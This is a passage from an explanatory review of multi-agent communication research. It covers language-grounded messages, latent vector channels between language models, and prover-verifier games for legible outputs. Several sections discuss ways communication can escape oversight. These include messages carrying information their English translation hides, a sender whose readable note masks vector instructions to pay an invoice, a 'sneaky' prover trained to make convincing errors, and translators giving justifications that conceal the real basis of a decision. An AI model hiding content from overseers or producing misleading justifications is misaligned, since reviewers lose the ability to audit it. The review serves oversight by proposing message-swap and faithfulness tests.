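$$L_{\text{capt}}=-\sum_k \log p(w_k\mid o,\,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

where $o$ is the observation and $w_k$ the $k$-th word of the description. A second loss teaches them to understand messages by giving a description and the situation it belongs to similar internal vectors, and mismatched pairs different ones.

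These agents had the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. They sent an average of 1.19 words per message. The agents they were compared with sent only two or four real numbers per message, and might have come closer with wider messages.

A version of LangGround was generally the best of the comparison methods, but its agents did no better than agents without messages in a task where two agents must find and stand on landmarks of the same colour. In that task, agents with an ordinary learned code nearly matched the language-trained ones. This version of LangGround compressed each message to four numbers, compared with 256 in the original, so its failure may be due more to the small channel than to LangGround itself.

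Words also worked better when agents from separate training runs formed a team. All the communicating agents did worse in these mixed teams, but the language-trained agents declined only moderately and stayed ahead. The LangGround agents declined about as much as agents using ordinary learned codes, apparently because vectors from different training runs could be close to the same English sentences and still be incompatible.

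The researchers also sent the agents messages by hand. When told that prey was in the north, agents moved north more often than without a message. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to go west. This experiment tests whether the receiver responds to the words' ordinary meanings, which similarity scores can't measure. No outside participants took part.

When rules can describe everything worth communicating, this approach is a better first choice than LangGround because operators can read the messages directly, without a translation step that could introduce errors. LangGround is better when nobody can write such rules but a language model can perform the task reasonably well.

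### GLC and the three-way conflict

LangGround uses a lot of bandwidth because each message is a vector of 256 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 32 bits per number. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way conflict between task performance, efficient communication and interpretability. Compact codes use little bandwidth but are usually arbitrary, while methods that tie messages to language have relied on large vectors. The paper's method, GLC, is meant to achieve all three goals. It uses an idea from the information bottleneck, which is to weigh the bandwidth a message uses against the information it conveys.

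A GLC agent compresses its observation into a 32-bit message made of discrete symbols. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_A L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_R L_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_C L_{\text{contra}}$$

The first term of the loss is for the task. The second uses a small network to turn the symbols into a vector, and pulls this vector towards the embedding of a sentence generated by GPT-4, as in LangGround. The third rewards messages from which the sender's encoded observation can be reconstructed. The fourth encourages different agents to send similar messages at about the same time in an episode, and makes these messages different from those in other episodes. $\lambda_R$ rises gradually during training.

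| Method | Bits per step | Steps, predators that see neighbouring squares | Steps, predators that see only their own | Steps, bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| No messages | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC needed the fewest steps in every task, though the autoencoder agents used slightly fewer bits in total. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators, GLC succeeded in 72% of episodes, the autoencoder method in 58% and LangGround in 40%. So tying messages to English doesn't always improve on a code without that constraint, and performance also depends heavily on the rest of the method.

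Small differences between these methods should be treated with caution, because the average for a team of GLC agents in the bomb task is 14.9 steps in this comparison but 18.2 in the test with new teammates. In that test, two GLC agents and one GPT-4 agent needed 18.7 steps, compared with 20.3 for the autoencoder agents. GLC therefore did better than the autoencoder agents, whereas LangGround had done worse, but the variation between episodes is again larger than the gap.

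GLC's messages were also closer to the GPT-4 sentences than LangGround's were. The comparison has LangGround's scores for the two predator games swapped by mistake. With the original scores, GLC's BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1) is 0.65 to LangGround's 0.45 when predators see only their own square, but only 0.54 to 0.52 when they can also see the neighbouring ones.

GLC reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In the harder predator game, raising $\lambda_R$ gradually instead of keeping it fixed cut the average number of steps from 9.6 to 8.7, but lowered BLEU from 0.65 to 0.62. Doubling the weight on English from 0.5 to 1 increased the number of steps there from 9.6 to 10.2, though it helped in the bomb task. Du and colleagues call the messages human-interpretable because they resemble GPT-4's sentences, but did not test them on people.

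### Does the message carry more than the sentence?

A vector that lies near an English sentence can contain information that isn't in the sentence. Suppose a message and a sentence both have vectors of length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The part of the message that points along the sentence then has length 0.8, and the part at right angles to it has length 0.6, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. If the vectors have 256 dimensions, that second part can point in any direction within the 255 dimensions at right angles to the sentence without changing the similarity. The message's length can also vary, because cosine similarity ignores length.

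GLC's messages are much smaller but can still carry more information than their English translations show. Each message has 32 bits, while GPT-4's recordings contain at most 1,874 examples per task, and choosing one of those takes less than 11 bits. That leaves 21 bits that the translation can't show. The receiver also works from the symbols themselves, not from the vector near the English sentence. Since the reconstruction loss rewards detail about the observation, the agents probably use some of the spare capacity.

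None of these papers measured directly how much the agents rely on such extra information. A variant of the message-shuffling test would do it:

1. Record many messages and the nearest sentence for each.
2. During a new episode, replace each message with one from another episode that has the same nearest sentence.
3. Keep everything else the receiver observes the same, and compare the reward.

If swapping messages that translate to the same sentence doesn't change the reward, the receiver needs only the information in the translation. If the reward drops, the receiver also relies on information the translation leaves out. For example, if success is 90% with the original messages, 80% after these swaps and 50% after an ordinary shuffle, then 10 of the 40 points gained from communication depend on information missing from the translation.

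A drop may come from a private code, or the list of sentences may just be too short, so that reports of prey at (1,0) and (1,1) get the same translation. Adding more precise sentences and repeating the swap would distinguish the two cases. If the drop remains, a probe trained on messages with the same translation can help identify what else they contain.

LangGround's trial with a GPT-4 teammate is only a partial test of this. GPT-4 saw only the sentences, and the team became slower, but GPT-4 also plays differently from the trained agents, which could also explain the slowdown. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents provide better evidence. Teams that used the rule-written descriptions throughout training did about as well as teams that chose their own words, so the agents' choice of words probably conveyed little of value beyond the descriptions. Drifted text is harder to judge. Agents in the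 translation game often ended their English with long rows of full stops, which may have been padding or may have told the receiver something. Deleting the full stops before the receiver reads the message would show whether they carried information.

### Why language can speed up learning

Although it adds a requirement, tying messages to human language can make agents learn faster. One reason is that it gets communication started. If the sender's messages mean nothing, the receiver does best to ignore them, and then the sender has no incentive to improve them. A few words with shared meanings give the receiver a reason to use the messages, which gives the sender a reason to improve them.

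Learning to describe observations also teaches agents what to notice. Toquebiau and colleagues trained one group to describe its observations without ever sending a message, and it did better than an ordinary silent group. Among agents that received perfect rule-generated descriptions, those that also learned the language did better than those that didn't. Agents that sent everything they saw did worse than any group that communicated in words. The rules cover only what matters for the task, so part of the benefit comes from the designer's knowledge of the task rather than from language itself.

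LangGround's examples also help in a third way. GPT-4's messages often mention its next move, and each agent computes its message and its action from the same internal state. Learning the messages therefore also teaches the agent to act like GPT-4, which was better than the trained agents at the bomb task. Li and colleagues give this as the main reason language didn't reduce performance. To find out how much the words contribute, researchers could train a comparison group to predict GPT-4's recorded actions without seeing its messages.

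Removing the language loss from GLC raised the average number of steps in the harder predator game from 9.1 to 10.9, so the loss had been helping the agents. Havrylov and Titov's agents, whose success nearly halved, had no such help because the statistics of English alone gave them no information about the task.

### When English lacks the words

Human language helps less when the task depends on distinctions that the available words don't make. Toquebiau and colleagues' language names nine directions, from "North" to "Center". If these divided an 18-by-18 grid into equal regions, a receiver told "North East" would still have 36 of the 324 squares to search. That is good enough for predators that can see some way around them. But the lack of precision may be one reason the language-trained agents struggled early in the landmark task, where agents see only the square they are standing on.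 In that task, agents using an ordinary learned code did nearly as well as the language-trained ones.

Often the missing words exist in English and the designer has left them out. Coordinates would fix the problem with the grid but make messages longer. Other distinctions, such as a particular pattern in sensor readings, have no convenient name. For these, the designer can introduce a new term, define it with examples and teach it to both the agents and the operators.

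When the vocabulary lacks words the agents need, they usually use one word for situations that call for different actions, or succeed with messages that people misread. Another sign is that reward rises noticeably and similarity to the reference sentences falls when the language loss gets less weight. Situations where agents trained with the lower weight act differently from those trained with the higher weight are worth examining before accepting the lower weight, because they show which words are missing.

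If the vocabulary can't be extended, agents can send a short free code alongside the English. The free part should be a small, separate field in the message so that engineers can log it and shuffle it on its own. The drop in reward when it is shuffled shows how much the team depends on information its operators can't read.

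## Text or internal vectors between language models

Teams of large language models already share English, but they can instead use latent communication, in which they pass each other internal vectors that people can't read. For each token (a word or part of one) it writes, a model computes a vector of thousands of numbers and uses it to pick the token. In a text exchange, it sends only the token. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 latent methods, estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the vector has room for more than 40,000. Much of that room may hold nothing the receiver needs, so the figures don't show how much a team loses by using text.

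### How Interlat works

Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, introduced, connects a sender that plans with a receiver that acts:

1. The sender writes a plan for the task. For each token, the software saves the vector from the network's last layer, called a hidden state.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales these vectors.
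3. The receiver gets the vectors as part of its input, in the place where the words of the plan would have gone.
4. The receiver chooses its actions one at a time.

The receiver has to learn to use the vectors. For each example, training replaces a random share of them, starting from the first, with the ordinary word vectors of the written plan, which makes learning more stable. One loss term rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to one from another task. A second term keeps its responses close to those the written plan would produce. Without the first term, success on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 58.8% because the receiver learned to ignore the messages.

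Du and colleagues tested Interlat mainly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. These are the success rates for two receivers, on tasks seen in training and on new ones:

| What the receiver gets | Qwen 7B, seen | Qwen 7B, new | Llama 8B, seen | Llama 8B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat vectors | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Written plan, after training on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
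| Written plan, in place of Interlat's vectors | 64.3% | 62.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| No plan, after training without plans | 65.7% | 62.7% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| Interlat vectors from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 63.4% |

The loss from using text depends on the text baseline. On new tasks, the Llama receiver scored 10 points higher with vectors than when it was given a written plan instead, but only 0.1 points higher than a receiver trained on written plans. The second comparison is fairer because each receiver was trained on the kind of message it got. By that comparison, Qwen lost 3.3 points from using text on seen tasks and 0.5 on new ones. A much smaller receiver, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 6.7 points on new tasks, so weak models may gain more from vectors.

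On a set of mathematics problems, text scored 38.4% overall and vectors scored 36.9%. Vectors did better only on the hardest problems, by 15.8% to 15.1%. Du and colleagues suggest that vectors keep several lines of reasoning open, while text commits the sender to one. A lead of less than one point is weak evidence for this explanation, though it could be true.

### Where the speed comes from

The full message has about 440 vectors and takes 9.19 seconds to produce, because the sender still has to generate the whole plan. To shorten it, Du and colleagues trained a separate sender that writes no words. This sender takes each of its hidden states as its next input and stops after a fixed number of steps. The receiver stays frozen while the new sender learns to produce short messages that have the same effect on the receiver as the long ones.

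| Message to the Qwen 7B receiver | Time to produce | Seen tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 9.19 s | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| 128 vectors, trained sender | 2.25 s | 68.1% | 62.9% |
| 8 vectors, trained sender | 0.20 s | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| 8 vectors, untrained sender | 0.39 s | 64.0% | 57.5% |

The reported speed-up of up to 24 times is a drop from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds. At that setting, the receiver did worse than one trained without any plan, which needs no message. Training the sender made eight-vector messages faster and better, but on new tasks the receiver still did worse with them than with no plan. The 128-vector messages are a more realistic choice. They were about four times as fast as the full message, with a success rate one point above written plans on seen tasks and two points below on new ones.

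Most of the gain in speed comes from sending shorter messages, and text can be shortened too. At about 50 tokens per second, the rate for the full message, a written plan of 64 tokens would take between one and two seconds. A builder who wants faster messages should therefore test short written plans before giving up readable messages.

Vectors also save time when the receiver would otherwise have to process a long text again. Many recent methods send the key-value cache, the record that a model's attention layers keep of everything read so far. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blends one model's cache into another's without training. The receiver starts answering up to 12.2 times sooner than it does with text, and its accuracy is up to 8.6 points higher than when it works alone.

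### When to choose each channel

Liu finds no general advantage for latent channels. They are most promising when two models work closely together, users don't need to see the intermediate messages, the models' internal representations are compatible, and delay matters. Text is better for debugging, safety reviews and work between organisations, and is the only option when a model is available only through an interface that hides its internal states.

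Even the speed advantage has conditions. According to Liu, sending vectors saves time only if

$$\frac{S}{B}+h<d$$

where $S$ is the size of the message, $B$ the bandwidth, $h$ the time for setting up the transfer, converting the vectors and inserting them into the receiver, and $d$ the time saved by not writing and reading text. Suppose a cache takes up one gigabyte and replaces nine seconds of writing and reading. Moving it takes 0.1 seconds between two processors linked at ten gigabytes per second, but ten seconds over a network a hundred times slower, where text would win.

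A hybrid channel sends a short readable statement along with the vectors. Liu recommends it where people need an audit trail, with a cryptographic link between the two parts so that nobody can replace the vectors unnoticed. The link can't show that the statement describes what the vectors contain. A sender could truthfully write "I checked the invoice" while also using the vectors to instruct the receiver to pay it. To check whether the statement matches the vectors, an evaluator would need the test from the previous section, which swaps messages that have the same readable meaning.

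### What happens when the message is about another question

Higher accuracy with a latent channel doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender told it. The causal audit in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, from July 2026, separates the effect of having any message from the effect of having the right one. It covers LatentMAS, a system that passes the sender's cache to the receiver, and runs each question with no message, with the sender's message, and with messages the sender produced for other questions. If $A$ is accuracy, then

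$$A_{\text{right}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{other}}-A_{\text{none}})+(A_{\text{right}}-A_{\text{other}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of getting some message of this kind, and the second is the value of its content. The audit used two sizes of the Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The effects in percentage points were:

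| Model and problems | Overall effect | Effect of a message about another question | Value of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | -1.00 | -6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | -2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Suppose the 4B model solves 90% of the GSM8K problems alone. A message about another problem would lower this to 83.83%, while the right message would lower it only to 89%. Comparing just 90% with 89% would suggest that the message hardly mattered, although its content raised accuracy by about five points. On MATH-500, the same comparison would overstate the effect of the content, because more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Perhaps any worked problem in the cache makes the model reason more carefully.

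These figures are rough. The 4B model's MATH-500 result comes from one run of 60 problems, so 6.67 points equal four problems, and the 95% interval is 0.42 to 12.50 points. In the audit, the receiver also produced a message for itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though this difference could be chance. Useful content in the sender's message therefore doesn't prove that a second model is worth running.

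Larger studies have since found that the content of the messages matters little on ordinary benchmarks. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran 500 questions in each of five runs and showed that Qwen3 models scored less than 2.8 points higher with the right cache than with one from another question. In a test with medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of method and benchmark and found that swapping changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points, even where communication had raised it by 15.44.

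The receiver in these benchmarks is given the whole question and can often answer it alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also built a task in which only the sender was given the facts, which were random pairings of made-up names and words. With four possible answers, the 8B receiver answered correctly every time with the right cache, and 23% to 25% of the time when the sender had been given irrelevant facts. So the channel can carry content, but most benchmarks don't require the receiver to use it. Builders therefore have reason to test with information that is split between the agents.

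A message about another question can mislead, however, so it isn't a neutral control. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, two agents each held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. Accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one from another question. The formula gives a content value of 34 points, but much of that comes from the wrong message lowering accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also found that swapped messages mislead. In their task, 64% of answers after a swap matched the other question's facts, compared with about 22% in the control group. Giving the sender irrelevant facts, as they did for that group, is a better control when the task allows it.

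### What an accuracy gap says about the price of text

The July audit compares latent messages with no message, so neither the loss of 1 point nor the gain of 15 is the price of using text. Even a direct comparison with text doesn't show how much information is lost by putting a message into words. If the receiver is equally good without messages in both cases, the gap is

$$A_{\text{latent}}-A_{\text{text}}=(g_{\text{latent}}-g_{\text{text}})+(c_{\text{latent}}-c_{\text{text}})$$

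where $g$ is the effect of getting a message about another question and $c$ is the value of the right content. Suppose vectors add 15 points, split into 8.33 and 6.67 as on MATH-500, and text adds 9, split into 1 and 8. Vectors then win by 6 points although text delivers more useful content.

Choosing text still lowers accuracy by those 6 points. But the vectors' advantage comes from something other than the sender's knowledge, so a builder may be able to get it without a hidden channel. One could give the receiver the same fixed vectors every time, or train it a little more, and keep the real communication in English. This is worth trying whenever swapped messages preserve most of the gain.

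Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much performance is lost when models send text instead of internal vectors. In their method, the sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets either the words of the draft or the cache entries the sender formed while writing it. The receiver did better with the cache entries in 33 of 35 settings, by 5.85 points on average. The content of the entries also mattered, since in one setting the receiver scored 78% with the right message, 36% with a swapped one and 37% with none. However, part of the advantage over text may come from training, because the connection for the vectors had been trained on answering questions, while the receiver read the text without extra training. Training a small add-on for reading drafts as text would make the comparison fairer.

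Vectors can also lose facts that text would preserve. With the Mistral-Nemo model, Cheng and colleagues' receivers scored 84% to 86% when they got the sender's private facts as a cache, and almost 100% when the facts were in the prompt. Putting the facts in the prompt isn't a fair test of a text channel, because the sender didn't have to choose what to write. But copying facts into a prompt is easy, and people can read the result.

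In both Wu and colleagues' method and Interlat's full-length messages, the sender writes ordinary text while producing the vectors. Engineers should log this text, since doing so adds almost no overhead. The log is only a partial record of the message because each vector also depends on whatever else the sender has read. Interlat's compressed messages produce no such text, so a team that uses them also loses this record.

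### Training text to be checkable

Even when models communicate in text, people may not be able to follow it. Training with reward can cause language drift between agents and can also make a single model's explanations unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model on grade-school mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. The model began to write longer solutions and work through each problem in several ways. Its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

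Their remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. The verifier stands in for a person who couldn't solve the problem but might be able to check a solution. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do.

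The prover's new solutions then go into the verifier's training data, so an error that the verifier missed in one round is less likely to get past it in the next. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejecting every incorrect one. This requires the helpful prover to write correct solutions that the verifier can tell apart from incorrect ones.

The two models must differ in ability, but not too much. The game worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about 1/1000 and 1/60 of the prover's. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The solutions were hard to read in both cases.

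The accuracy lost in this way is called the legibility tax. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The paper reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the other model, so the starting accuracy must have been around 40%.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that are easy for a small verifier to check are easy for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover's solutions, people became faster and more accurate from round to round.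 By the end, they did about as well as with solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

This is some of the best evidence in the field that training can make text easier for people to check, but it comes from easy problems with known answers. There is weaker evidence that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. Because the sneaky prover has been trained to write convincing errors, anyone who uses this method should keep it away from users.

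### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier and gets a penalty if its final answer differs from the solver's. As in the original game, a sneaky translator tries to make the verifier accept wrong answers.

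| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. However, the ordinary game is a weak comparison because it achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement here, compared with half in the original experiment. Kim and Lee also point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof. The real saving is therefore probably smaller than 35 points. The translator also adds time and expense because it writes every solution a second time.

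Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is unknown whether people find them easier to check. Their own example gives some reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 on one day and three times as many the next. After eight rounds, the translator's solution gives 42 for the first day, works out 126 for the second, and states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A hurried reader might well prefer the wrong solution, because its answer matches the last line of working.

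### Does the translation show how the answer was reached?

Nothing in the training ensures that the translation follows the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution. The translator is instructed to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure this, so a translator that found a neater argument of its own would score just as well. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction about their own method, in which a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, whatever reasoning produced it.

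A justification that can be checked may be enough for a mathematics problem, since a proof is valid regardless of how it was produced. It is not enough for an engineer who wants to know why an agent made a mistake, or for a safety reviewer who wants to know what the agent was trying to do. Suppose an agent rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator then justifies the decision by the applicant's income. The justification may be correct and easy to check but still hide the fact that the agent based its decision on the postcode.

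Translation is also risky when the solver is wrong, which here was 43% of the time. The translator must then argue for a wrong answer, and in Kim and Lee's proof it has the same role as the sneaky translator, which is to trick the verifier. Among versions of wrong answers, the reward they used in practice scores mildly convincing ones highest, very convincing ones lower, and unconvincing ones lowest. A polished translation is therefore not evidence that the answer is right unless the verifier or the reader can catch the error.

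A simple test of how closely a translator follows its source is to give it two solutions that reach the same answer by different routes, or a solution before and after altering a step in a way that leaves the answer unchanged. If the translation doesn't change to match, the translator is producing its own argument. Even a translator that passes conveys only what the solver wrote, which may differ from what the solver computed. A team that uses a translator should keep the solver's original text next to each translation and consult it when investigating why the system acted as it did.
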